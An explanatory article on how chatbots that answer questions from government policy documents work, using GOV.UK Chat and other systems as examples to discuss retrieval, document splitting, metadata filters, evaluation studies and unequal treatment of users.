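# Chatbots that answer questions from policy documents: design, failures and fairness to users

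## What a policy-document chatbot is and who uses one

A policy-document chatbot answers questions about laws, official rules, guidance or policy papers. It searches a collection of documents that its operator has chosen, passes the parts that match the question to a large language model, and returns the model's reply, usually with links to the source documents. Several governments offer one to the public. Britain's is GOV.UK Chat, which draws on the guidance published on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, opened the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK phone app in 2026. Other policy-document chatbots serve only the staff of a ministry or an advice organisation.

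### The parts, and one question's way through them

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how writing tends to continue. Given a prompt, it produces a reply one token at a time, each likely to follow everything before it. A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words come to about four tokens. Training sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Whatever the model has learned about pension ages is spread across those weights, so there is no entry on pensions to look up or correct.

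The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. The instructions, the question and any supplied documents must all fit inside it, and text left outside has no effect on the answer.

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that represents the meaning of a text. A separate, smaller model computes it and is trained to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. A cosine near 1 means that the arrows point in almost the same direction.

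A single embedding for a forty-page document would blur its subjects together, so operators cut documents into passages, often a section or a few paragraphs long, and store an embedding for each. A component called the retriever scores the passages against a question and returns the highest-scoring few.

*GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, includes the sample question "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR, or Unique Taxpayer Reference, is the number the tax authority uses to identify a taxpayer. When someone types this question into the app, software first looks for patterns such as an email address or a card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. A model then separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that published guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS)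 calls this step question routing in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Guidance can answer the UTR question, so an embedding model turns it into numbers and the retriever compares them with those of roughly 700,000 stored passages. People get a UTR by registering for Self Assessment, the British system of tax returns, so the passage they need may share almost no words with the question. The embeddings are there to match the two by meaning. A second scoring step, called re-ranking, then reorders the matches to favour the types of document that GDS's content specialists rated as more current and relevant. The program builds a prompt from the question, the chosen passages with their page headings, and an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. The model, which in October 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writes the answer, or a partial one if the guidance covers only part of the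 question. A model then checks the reply for tone, quality and any advice it should not contain. The user receives the answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

### Why search instead of retraining

This method is generally called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It addresses two weaknesses of closed-book answers, which a model gives from its training alone. Training stops on some date, so the model has no record of a benefit rate that changed the following month. The weights also do not record where information came from, so nobody can trace the answer to a source. A closed-book answer may also contain a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that no source supports. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the official guidance for the app's users, warns them of this. Putting documents in the prompt gives the model current text to work from and gives the reader something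 to check. An answer is grounded if the supplied passages support every claim in it.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook's AI research laboratory, named the method in their 2020 paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-writing model to an index of Wikipedia, divided into 21 million passages of a hundred words. They trained the writing model together with the part that turns questions into embeddings. When they replaced an index from 2016 with one from 2018, the system's answers about who held political offices changed to match, without further training.

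The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses a commercial model for its chatbot without further training, because retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes the information easy to update. When a page changes, the operator replaces its passages and their embeddings. Retraining would take a new training run each time, and the old rule could remain in the model's weights beside the new one. A reader of GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) asked whether the team had trained the chatbot on the whole government site. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, replied that it had not and recommended RAG for information that "changes daily".

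Putting every document into the prompt would avoid both retraining and searching, and this can work for a single handbook. But GOV.UK has 700,000 passages, which even at a hundred words each would come to 70 million words, far more than Claude Sonnet 4 could take in. GDS hit the limit with far less text in its first experiment, when it sent whole pages to an OpenAI model with a context window of about 16,000 tokens. Some questions went unanswered because a single page was too long. Context windows have since grown much larger, but the model must still process the whole prompt for every question, and longer prompts need more memory. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, describe a chatbot for Portuguese public services that they built to run on their own machines. They limited its context window to 10,000 tokens to save memory,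 and they supply at most three documents per question.

A model that uses RAG still has what it learned in training. GOV.UK Chat's prompt includes an instruction to disregard that knowledge, but a model can follow such an instruction imperfectly, and Gregory claimed only that the 2023 version relied "mainly" on the retrieved pages. The links help, but a link shows only which page the program supplied, so readers have to open the page to check whether the answer follows from it.

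### Three kinds of user

Members of the public ask about their own affairs. DSIT's examples, reported in Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, include how to find out how much State Pension one will get and how to set up a limited company. Since its release, GOV.UK Chat has had most demand for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Portugal's counterpart, the virtual assistant on the gov.pt portal, opened in January 2025. According to Branco and colleagues, it covers more than 2,300 public services, from passport applications to the registration of a newborn, and requires no login. Many of these users have never read the rules they ask about, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong answer. The UK government is interested in chatbots partly because they could reduce phone calls. DSIT told Civil Service World that some government call centres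 take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries, an estimate made before anyone could count the calls saved.

A caseworker helps members of the public claim benefits or use services, for instance as an adviser at a charity. Caseworkers can phrase a question in the terms the rules use, and they have enough training to doubt an answer that looks odd. Their clients usually don't see the chatbot or its links, but are still affected by the result.

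Officials and researchers use the same kind of chatbot to study policy. *HERMeS*, a chatbot for staff at HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, retrieves the extracts from internal documents that are closest to a question and answers from them. Analysts tend to ask broader questions than the public does, such as how a department's position has shifted over ten years or which of sixty national strategies mention a given risk. A retriever that returns only the best few passages suits these questions poorly, because it can miss documents that would change the conclusion even when every passage it returns is relevant and supports the answer.

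The clearest usage figure for 2026 is for GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service released without publicity on 26 March. By the formal launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Totals in the United States are far larger. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report over 70 million interactions with the chatbots of the tax, social security and public health agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, lists 11 voice bots and two chatbots at the tax agency alone, with nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before.

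Those totals are a poor guide to the use of policy-document chatbots, because many government chatbots are of an older, scripted or rule-based type. The review *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* explains that decision trees and fixed rules steer the conversation in these chatbots. Staff write the replies in advance, so the chatbot cannot invent a rule or answer a question that nobody foresaw. The US Social Security Administration's telephone chatbot seems to be close to this type. It gives responses to 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month on the agency's national line in fiscal 2025, but the chatbot's share is unstated. GAO's count for the tax agency does not separate scripted bots from the rest either.

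### Why policy questions are hard

Childcare support is one of the subjects on which GDS says its chatbot has been most helpful, but questions about it can be hard to answer. A parent might ask, "Can I get free childcare?" In England in autumn 2025, working parents could get 30 free hours a week in term time from when their child was nine months old until the child started school. Each parent had to expect to earn at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, with exceptions for parents on parental leave and couples in which one partner received certain disability or carer's benefits, among others. Neither parent could have an "adjusted net income" above £100,000, so a couple earning £99,000 each qualified, but a couple earning £101,000 and £20,000 did not.

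"Adjusted net income" looks like an everyday phrase but is a tax term. A parent who earns £104,000 and pays £5,000 of it into a pension before tax has an adjusted net income of £99,000 and still qualifies for the childcare. GOV.UK defines the term on a different page from the childcare rules. If the retriever returns only the childcare page, the model lacks the definition and may treat "income" as salary. It may then tell a parent who qualifies that they don't, in a fluent answer with a correct link.

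Place and date matter as much. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own schemes, and before September 2025 the parents of a one-year-old in England got 15 hours of funded childcare, so an outdated page yields an outdated answer. Federal countries add more levels of government. For a question about San Francisco, Liu and colleagues accept the websites of the city, California and the federal government as authoritative.

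Liu and colleagues built a test of 4,097 multiple-choice questions from government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. To write the wrong options, they changed a threshold, reversed a condition, moved a deadline, named a different body or reordered the steps. These changes are a fair list of the ways policy answers go wrong, and each leaves a sentence as plausible as the original. They also required that a single page answer each question, which makes the test easier to mark but leaves out questions that depend on cross-references, such as those about adjusted net income. Scores may therefore overstate how well a system will perform in use, where such questions come up.

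The parent in the example also left out the child's age, the household's earnings and where in the country they live. Pete Kowalczyk, of the British government's AI Studio, found in conversation logs from a RAG chatbot covering all of GOV.UK that replying immediately can lead the chatbot to misinterpret what the person needs. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk proposes modelling the exchange on a good conversation between two people. In the parent's case, an adviser would begin by asking how old the child is.

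### What unequal treatment means

A policy-document chatbot treats people unequally if it works worse for some groups, if some groups find it harder to access, or if its mistakes harm some groups more, whether or not anyone intended the difference. This can happen even when error rates are equal. If two claimants miss a payment because the chatbot gave them the same wrong deadline, the one without savings may fall behind on rent while the other can wait for the next payment.

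GOV.UK Chat runs only in a smartphone app. When a reader asked what the Government Digital Service had designed for people without a smartphone, the team answered that the website can still be used on any device and that the team plans to explore a web version of the chatbot. People without a smartphone can still reach the guidance, but they have to find and interpret the right page themselves, which is work the chatbot is meant to save its users.

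A chatbot can answer some users better than others because of the documents in its collection. One stocked with national guidance serves a homeowner with an income tax question better than a tenant whose problem depends on local council rules. Mistakes can also harm people who don't use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues recount that New York City's MyCity chatbot told small business owners they could fire employees who report harassment. An owner who acted on that would have taken a legal risk, and the employee would have lost a job.

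## Choosing, updating and splitting the documents

Software has to turn the GOV.UK website into a searchable collection before GOV.UK Chat can answer questions from it. The site has over 700,000 pages. About 100,000 of them were in the chatbot's collection in October 2025, according to DSIT, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) cited 80,000 pages of guidance when it launched the chatbot the following May. Roughly six in seven pages are therefore left out, and however good the model is, the chatbot can't answer a question if the answer appears only on those pages.

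### What goes in and what stays out

GDS leaves pages out mainly to stop the chatbot from repeating personal data, which government departments sometimes have a legal reason to publish. Its filter removes whole documents when their metadata (information stored about a document, such as its type, publisher and date) suggests that they are likely to contain personal data. This errs on the side of privacy, but it also removes any general guidance in those documents. If the filter misses a page, a developer can add the page's identifier to an exclusion list and run a command that deletes its passages, as GDS's developer page *Excluding content from the index* explains.

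Another developer page, *Message Queue consumption*, gives further conditions. A page enters the collection only if the software supports its template, the page is in English and its publisher has not withdrawn it. When a page stops meeting these conditions, the software deletes its stored passages. Withdrawn pages would be a particular hazard because a passage cut from the middle would reach the prompt without the notice that website visitors see at the top of the page.

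The collection is also limited to GOV.UK. It has nothing from the website of the Office for National Statistics, or from the separate sites where people use services such as Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes.

Some exclusions leave out more detailed documents. GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance that HMRC, the British tax authority, publishes on GOV.UK, but not HMRC's manuals, which go into far more depth. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that the chatbot may therefore be unsuitable for complex tax questions. The guidance can be enough for common questions. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked in May 2026 whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the threshold for registering as savings income above £10,000. An accountant with a harder question can open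 the manual, but a taxpayer who has complicated affairs and no accountant probably doesn't know that it exists.

### Labels that travel with the text

The system needs to store each passage with its issuer, date, place and status, because the text seldom repeats them. A clause from a bill that never passed reads much like a clause from an act in force.

A program can use these labels as a filter, discarding every passage with the wrong label before scoring begins. It can also add them to the passage as text, so that they influence the match without deciding it. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that uses the second method. The system searches AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a collection of AI laws, standards and policy papers maintained by researchers at Purdue and Georgetown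 universities. Each passage includes its document's name, date, issuing authority and subject tags as added text. Even so, when the team asked about policies enacted by Virginia, one version of the retriever returned a West Virginia bill in sixth place. A filter on the issuer would have removed it if the program could tell from the question which state the user meant.

GDS uses metadata to filter pages, re-rank passages and give the model a description of the page each passage comes from. It can do this because GOV.UK's publishing software already records the metadata for each page. A small advice charity with a folder of PDFs would have to add the metadata itself.

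### Splitting, and the exception that gets lost

The simplest way to cut a document into passages is to count characters. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) uses this method as its baseline, with passages of 512 characters, or about 85 English words. Each passage repeats the last 128 characters of the one before, so that a sentence on the boundary may still appear whole in one of them. A variant called recursive splitting tries to cut at blank lines, then at line breaks, then at spaces, until the pieces are short enough.

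Fixed-length splitting can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose a government pays a benefit called the Winter Heating Supplement, and the official page about it is 1,500 characters long. The page opens with the rule that people aged 66 or over with savings below £10,000 can claim, followed by the rates, the application process and the deadline. The last sentence is "This does not apply to anyone who has lived in a care home for more than 12 weeks." Fixed-length splitting with the settings above produces four passages, with the rule in the first and the exception in the fourth.

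A woman asks, "My father is 80 and has £3,000 in savings. Can he get the Winter Heating Supplement?" The first passage matches her question on age, savings and the name of the benefit. The fourth mentions none of these. Its "this" refers to something three passages back, and its embedding places it near other texts about care homes. If the retriever returns the best three passages, they may well be the rule, the rates and the application process. The model replies that her father qualifies and explains how to apply. The passages support every claim in that answer, so it is grounded, but it is wrong if her father moved into a care home last year. She had no reason to mention the care home because she didn't know it mattered.

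The 128 repeated characters would keep an exception with its rule if it came in the next sentence, but not if it came at the foot of the page. Splitting by heading works better. If the exception has its own heading, such as "Who cannot claim", the passage stays whole, and the program can attach the headings above it. The text then begins with the name of the benefit and the words "who cannot claim", so it matches a question about eligibility much more closely. However, the exception is still in a separate passage from the rule and can rank fourth.

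*LabourCrew* (2026) describes a system for questions on labour law that stores each proviso (a clause that limits a rule) as a separate passage linked to its rule. When the program finds the rule, it can follow the link and fetch the proviso too, whatever the proviso's own search score. This works for statutes because their numbering and set phrases let software recognise provisos. Guidance in plain English often puts exceptions in ordinary sentences, which are harder to detect.

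GOV.UK Chat splits web pages at headings of levels 2 to 6, out of the six levels that web pages use. According to *govuk-chat*, the project's description for developers, a passage is usually one heading with the text that belongs to it. The 100,000 pages produce roughly 700,000 passages.

Tests generally favour splitting documents by their structure. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods across six subject areas and five embedding models, and found that methods that follow a document's structure or adapt to its content frequently beat splitting at fixed lengths. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) tried several methods on German law and found significant differences in retrieval performance. Some methods group sentences by similarity of meaning, but similarity is a doubtful guide in law, because a rule and its exception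 use nearly the same words to opposite effect. *StrucChunk* (2026) follows the structure and puts the law, chapter and section at the top of each passage. Its method covered every section of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with 40.3% fewer passages than recursive splitting. Simple code can extract the law, chapter and section from the document, without a model to summarise the text.

Retrieval scores depend on what the testers marked as relevant. If they marked only the rule, a retriever gets a perfect score for returning the rule without the exception. And no way of splitting a page helps when the missing text is on another page, as with the definition of "adjusted net income" in the childcare example.

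Researchers divide each AGORA document by hand into short, self-contained sections when they add it, and Mathur and colleagues used those sections unchanged as passages. The 947 documents yield 7,893 passages averaging 226 words, and over 99% are shorter than 1,000 words. A person who understands the document can keep an exception in the same passage as its rule, so this is probably the safest method for difficult texts. But it doesn't scale. At one minute each, 700,000 passages would take one person more than six working years, and GOV.UK changes every day.

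### Embedding and updating

GDS tested several embedding models and chose Amazon's Titan for its balance of quality and efficiency. The resulting database took up 36.9 gigabytes in October 2025. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so changing the model would mean recomputing all 700,000.

Updating takes less computation. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, GOV.UK's publishing system sends a message containing the new version, and the chatbot's software picks it up. According to *Message Queue consumption*, the software locks the page's web address so that two versions can't overwrite each other, and checks that it doesn't already hold a newer one, since messages can arrive out of order. It then applies the conditions on template, language and status, splits the page again and compares the new passages with those it has stored. Only passages that are new or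 different get new embeddings. If a benefit rate changes in one section of a long guide, the other sections keep their existing embeddings.

The update process can fail unnoticed. When the software meets an error that its developers anticipated, it puts the message back in the queue and tries again. It discards the message if the error is a new kind, because retrying would not fix a fault in the code. The old text may then remain in the collection until a developer fixes the fault and sends the page through again. Even when the software works, it updates the collection only after a department publishes a change, so if the department forgets to amend a page after a rule changes, both the website and the chatbot keep the outdated rule.

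### A curated archive against the open web

GDS chose a closed collection rather than letting the model search the open web for each question. In 2026 a team in Iceland tested both approaches on the same questions, using Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland website that explains the European Union to Icelanders. The site is state-funded but editorially independent. It opened in 2011, during Iceland's bid to join the EU, and was largely dormant after the talks stopped in 2013. The university was reviving it for a referendum on 29 August 2026 about whether to resume the talks. Voters rejected the proposal (ABC News, 2026, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*).

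*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares an archive mode and a web mode, both tested before the relaunch. In archive mode, the program searched about 670 of the service's articles, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013, and passed the closest matches to one of Google's Gemini models. In web mode, a Gemini model searched the web itself and chose which pages to use. Its prompt included a list of trusted sites to prefer and an instruction to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan websites.

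The service had no users yet, so the team had a model write questions from material on a fact-checking site that followed the referendum debate. A second model checked that each question made sense on its own. The 287 questions ranged from the history of the accession bid to common misconceptions about the EU, and the system answered each one in both modes. Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, assessed 449 of the 574 answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations in total. The reviewers marked each answer yes or no on seven criteria and could separately flag any source it cited.

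Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, and archive answers in only 48.5%. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8. In 87% of the archive failures, the model abstained, writing that the archive did not hold enough information. The 48.5% therefore reflects the archive's coverage more than the model's writing ability.

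The result was reversed for sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187) and in 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers applied different tests. They could flag an archive article only as outdated, on the grounds that editors had already vetted it, and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They could not flag archive articles as slanted, so the study did not measure how many were. Web answers also cited 5.8 sources on average, so each had several chances to be flagged. About 10% of web citations were flagged.

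The web figure is still worrying by itself. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan or that the page was an opinion piece. But most of these flags are one person's judgement. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, which is too few to tell how much reviewers would agree.

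The comparison changes again when it includes only answers that addressed the question. An archive answer of "there is not enough information" also tends to fail on accuracy and readiness for publication, which lowers all of the archive's scores.

| Share of evaluations passing | All: archive | All: web | Answered only: archive | Answered only: web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
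| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Among answered questions, the gap in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but the archive's leads on language and readiness for publication are too large for that. Einarsson and colleagues rightly call this part exploratory, because the archive answered only the questions that its articles happened to cover, while the web answered nearly everything. The two columns on the right therefore describe different sets of questions. They support the limited claim that where a vetted collection covers the subject, its answers are at least as good as those from the web.

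Readers could not have spotted the weak sources from the writing. Web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the rest in whether they addressed the question, read well or avoided hallucinations. However, reviewers' overall verdicts did differ: they judged 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the others.

### Why a list of trusted sites did little

The reviewers found all these weak sources even though the prompt listed trusted sites. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions through web mode twice more, once with the list and once without it. With the list, 21% of citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% without it.

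That is less surprising given how the list worked. It was text in the prompt, and nothing in the program blocked pages from other sites. The model decided what to search for and open, and its instructions allowed other reputable sources on matters the listed sites did not cover. Many of the listed sites were institutional, such as the EU's law database and Iceland's statistics office, and contain little about the two sides' arguments, which were the subject of 83 of the 287 questions. The experiment also counted only whether the model kept to the list, and a citation from outside it isn't necessarily bad.

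A program could enforce the list by discarding every page not on it, but it would then be back to a curated collection that can't answer some questions. As a compromise, Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own archive to the sites that web mode can draw on. They had kept it off the list for the test, and reviewers noticed answers that relied on a weaker page when a better Evrópuvefur article existed.

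### Whose questions the collection leaves out

The gaps in a collection usually depend on who built it and when. Evrópuvefur's archive stops in 2013. As expected, 59% of archive-mode evaluations of questions about positions in the current debate recorded no answer. But the figure for historical background was 55%, which suggests that age was not the only problem. A few hundred articles written during one accession bid may not cover enough topics.

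The US Congress issued more than half of AGORA's 947 documents, and nearly all of them date from the last few years. This helps someone studying Congress but can mislead someone comparing countries, because a question that names no country will tend to bring back American passages. When Mathur and colleagues ran their tests, AGORA had no documents on AI in South Korea's public sector, and a question about it returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. Even the American coverage was incomplete, as it lacked the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year.

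The sharpest exclusion on GOV.UK is by language. Some of the site's guidance also exists in Welsh, but the chatbot uses none of the Welsh text. This exclusion seems to have been carried over from the site's search tools rather than newly decided for AI. *Which documents to index* (2023), a record of design choices for the site's ordinary search engine, explains that other languages were left out because the existing search could not handle them well. Big Issue, a British magazine sold by people in poverty, reported criticism that an English-only chatbot misses people who speak English as a second language and often need more help to claim benefits. Adding their languages would take more than a change to the filter, because there is little official guidance in most of them.

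Opening the search to the whole web doesn't solve this for a small language. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and there was little reliable material in it on many of the referendum questions. Such gaps also make manipulation easier. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the responses tested, and later research attributed such citations mainly to a lack of authoritative coverage of the subject. Speakers of small languages therefore get fewer answers from a chatbot that searches a curated collection, and more doubtful sources from one that searches the open web.

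Filling gaps in the documents costs money. Evrópuvefur needed 87 contributors to write its original 742 articles, and the service then stalled for more than a decade. A council or a small country has fewer people to write and maintain such material, but its residents' questions are no simpler.

### Who decides which sources count

Einarsson and colleagues resist the natural conclusion that public bodies should curate a chatbot's sources, because whoever keeps the approved list gains editorial power, which is awkward for a public body to hold. A search engine at least gives readers a list of results they can inspect. Users of a curated chatbot can't see which sources the operator has left out, or tell whether a source was excluded because it was unreliable or merely because it was inconvenient.

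Their own list shows how hard the judgement is. The list, taken from the fact-checking site, included European Movement Ireland among its reputable news outlets, yet one reviewer flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it. The list left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Web mode never cited RÚV in the 287 original answers, but cited it 50 times in each half of the later experiment, with the list and without. Einarsson and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. The later runs took place a few days after the originals and recorded citations in another format, and either change may have altered which sources the model used.

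How serious the objection is depends on the question. If someone asks how to register for Self Assessment, the government's own page is the best source because the government sets the procedure. But a ministry's collection of articles on whether Iceland should join the EU would have been suspect, however carefully its staff had picked them, because the government had proposed the referendum. Many policy questions lie between these two. A claimant whose benefit has been stopped may need to know how a tribunal or an advice charity reads the rule, and a collection of official guidance contains only the government's reading.

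Searching the open web also involves editorial choices. The search engine ranks the pages and the model picks among them, by criteria that nobody at the public service has set or can easily examine. An approved list at least has an owner who is accountable for it. In the original web answers, the Icelandic news outlets that the model cited had audiences politically to the right of the population as a whole.

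That makes it more important for the owner to publish the choices. Einarsson and colleagues propose showing readers where material came from and why the service cites it, having independent experts label sources, or letting users restrict a search to the kinds of source they accept. They have not tested any of these on users. GDS already discloses a good deal, including the conditions for entry and the main categories it leaves out. It keeps its list of individually excluded pages in a private code repository. This is defensible when pages are excluded because of personal data, since publishing the list would point people to them. GDS could publish the number of pages on the list and the reasons for excluding them without that risk.

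## Finding the passages that bear on a question

A retriever scores every stored passage against the question and passes the k highest-scoring ones to the model, where k is a number the operator chooses. Portugal's assistant supplies at most three documents, and the AGORA system supplies 20 passages. The model receives nothing else from the collection, so if k is 3 and the passage needed to answer the question ranks fourth, the model answers without it.

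### Scoring a passage

Keyword scoring counts the words that a question and a passage share. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a value for every word t of the question q that also occurs in the passage p:

score(q, p) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |p| / L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length and L is the average length. The settings k₁ and b are commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. For a word that occurs in n of N passages, it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). Among 700,000 passages, a word found in 7,000 of them has an IDF of 4.6, and a word found in half of them has an IDF of 0.7. The rest of the formula limits how much repetition adds to the score. In a passage of average length, this part is 1 for a word that occurs once and just under 2 for a word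 that occurs ten times.

Keyword scoring is good at finding a form number or a section reference, but it misses a passage that says "increase" if the user wrote "put up".

Embedding search handles that case better, because the two phrases have similar embeddings. It ranks passages by cosine similarity, which can be written as

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The weakness of representing a whole passage with one list of numbers is that a detail such as a year or the name of a province has little effect on the list.

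ColBERT, the retriever that Mathur and colleagues used on AGORA, keeps a separate embedding for every token. Its score is

S(q, p) = Σₜ maxₛ sim(uₜ, vₛ)

where uₜ is the embedding of the question's token t and vₛ that of the passage's token s. For each token in the question, the program finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these best matches. If the question is "rent notice" and the passage contains "rent" (similarity 1.0) and "warning" (say 0.7), the score is 1.7. The price is storage. An average AGORA passage has 226 words, or about 300 tokens, so it needs about 300 embeddings instead of one.

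### One question over six passages

Suppose a country has two provinces, Eastmark and Westmark, each with its own tenancy law. In November 2026 a tenant in Eastmark asks, "How much notice must my landlord give before putting up my rent?" Eastmark lengthened the notice period from one month to three in January 2026. The table lists six passages from the collection with invented scores. The last column comes from a re-ranker, explained below.

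| | Passage | Cosine | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Westmark, 2026: "Your landlord must give you two months' notice before putting up your rent." | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| B | Eastmark, 2025: "Your landlord must give you one month's notice before putting up your rent." | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| C | Eastmark, 2026: how to challenge a rent increase that seems too high | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| D | Eastmark, 2026: "The notice period for an increase under section 11 is three months." | 0.76 | 0.91 |
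| E | Eastmark, 2026: "Section 11 does not cover lodgers who share a kitchen with the landlord." | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| F | Eastmark, 2026: notice to end a tenancy | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Passage D governs, and E contains an exception that may apply to this tenant, so both are relevant. With k set to 3, the model receives A, B and C. It will probably answer "two months" or "one month", both wrong, and link to an official page.

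Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k results. If a question has two relevant passages, ranked fourth and fifth, Recall@3 is 0, Recall@4 is 1/2 and Recall@5 is 1. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 1/4 in this example. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average reciprocal rank over all the test questions. If a second question had a relevant passage in first place, the MRR for the two would be (1/4 + 1) / 2, or 0.625.

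A system can score much better on one of these measures than on the other. On 50 test questions about AI policy, ColBERT had an MRR of 0.64 but a Recall@5 of 0.22. It usually ranked something relevant near the top but left most of the other relevant passages out of its top five. Mathur and colleagues then trained it further on questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. The version with the highest MRR reached 0.75, and its Recall@5 rose to 0.29, but its Recall@20 fell from 0.59 to 0.48. That version is better suited to someone who wants one good passage than to an analyst surveying a field. The comparison somewhat favours the original version, because the team had used it to choose which passages to mark.

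One way to repair the tenant's ranking is to raise k to 5, which brings in both D and E. The prompt then contains three different notice periods, and the two wrong ones are worded more plainly. The model needs each passage's place and date to choose correctly. The extra passages also add processing to every question, including those that k = 3 already handled.

Re-ranking scores the top candidates again, usually with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together and outputs a single score. It can match D to the question although D mentions neither landlord nor rent, so D moves up to third. But A and B answer the question just as directly, and nothing in their text rules them out. C drops out of the top three, but E, which holds the exception, only reaches fourth place. A cross-encoder is also slower than embedding search because it has to run once for every candidate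 after the question arrives, whereas the system can compute passage embeddings in advance. Re-ranking also can't recover a passage that the first search left out of the candidates.

Before scoring, a metadata filter removes passage A because of its place and passage B because of its date. The top three passages are then C, D and E, which re-ranking reorders to D, E and C.

| Method | Passages the model receives | Recall | Reciprocal rank |
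|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, k = 3 | A, B, C | 0 | 1/4 |
| Embeddings, k = 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 1/4 |
| Re-rank all six, keep 3 | A, B, D | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Filter by place and date, k = 3 | C, D, E | 1 | 1/2 |
| Filter, then re-rank, keep 3 | D, E, C | 1 | 1 |

The filter needs accurate labels and a known place and date. The tenant didn't mention Eastmark, so the program has to ask for the place or guess it. If someone has mislabelled D, the filter removes it unnoticed. A strict filter for "Eastmark" would also remove national laws that apply there, unless the program is set to keep them. The filter has to use the date of the event, which may differ from today's. For example, if the landlord's letter arrived in December 2025, B is the right passage.

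A softer option is to weight passages by their metadata. If the program multiplies the scores of old editions by 0.9, B falls to 0.78, still above D. Multiplying by 0.85 lowers B to 0.74, below D. A wrong label does less harm with a weight than with a filter, but someone has to tune the weight, and a value that works for one question may fail for another.

Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026), in *TRACE*, tested exact filters on a directory of about 800 food pantries in Kansas. Text search alone had a Recall@3 of 0.40, and selecting pantries by location and opening hours first raised it to 0.91. The test gave the filter an advantage, because the team had worked out the correct answers to its 1,000 generated questions by filtering the same directory. When a question doesn't name a place, their program asks for a town, county or postal code.

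### Merging lists and weighting documents

Many systems run keyword and embedding searches side by side, which developers call hybrid search. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so programs often merge the rankings instead, by reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each list, and its score is the sum. If an adviser types "section 11 notice period", and passage D ranks fourth by embeddings and first by keywords, its score is 1/64 + 1/61, or 0.0320. Passage A, first by embeddings and fifth by keywords, scores 0.0318, so D ranks just above it.

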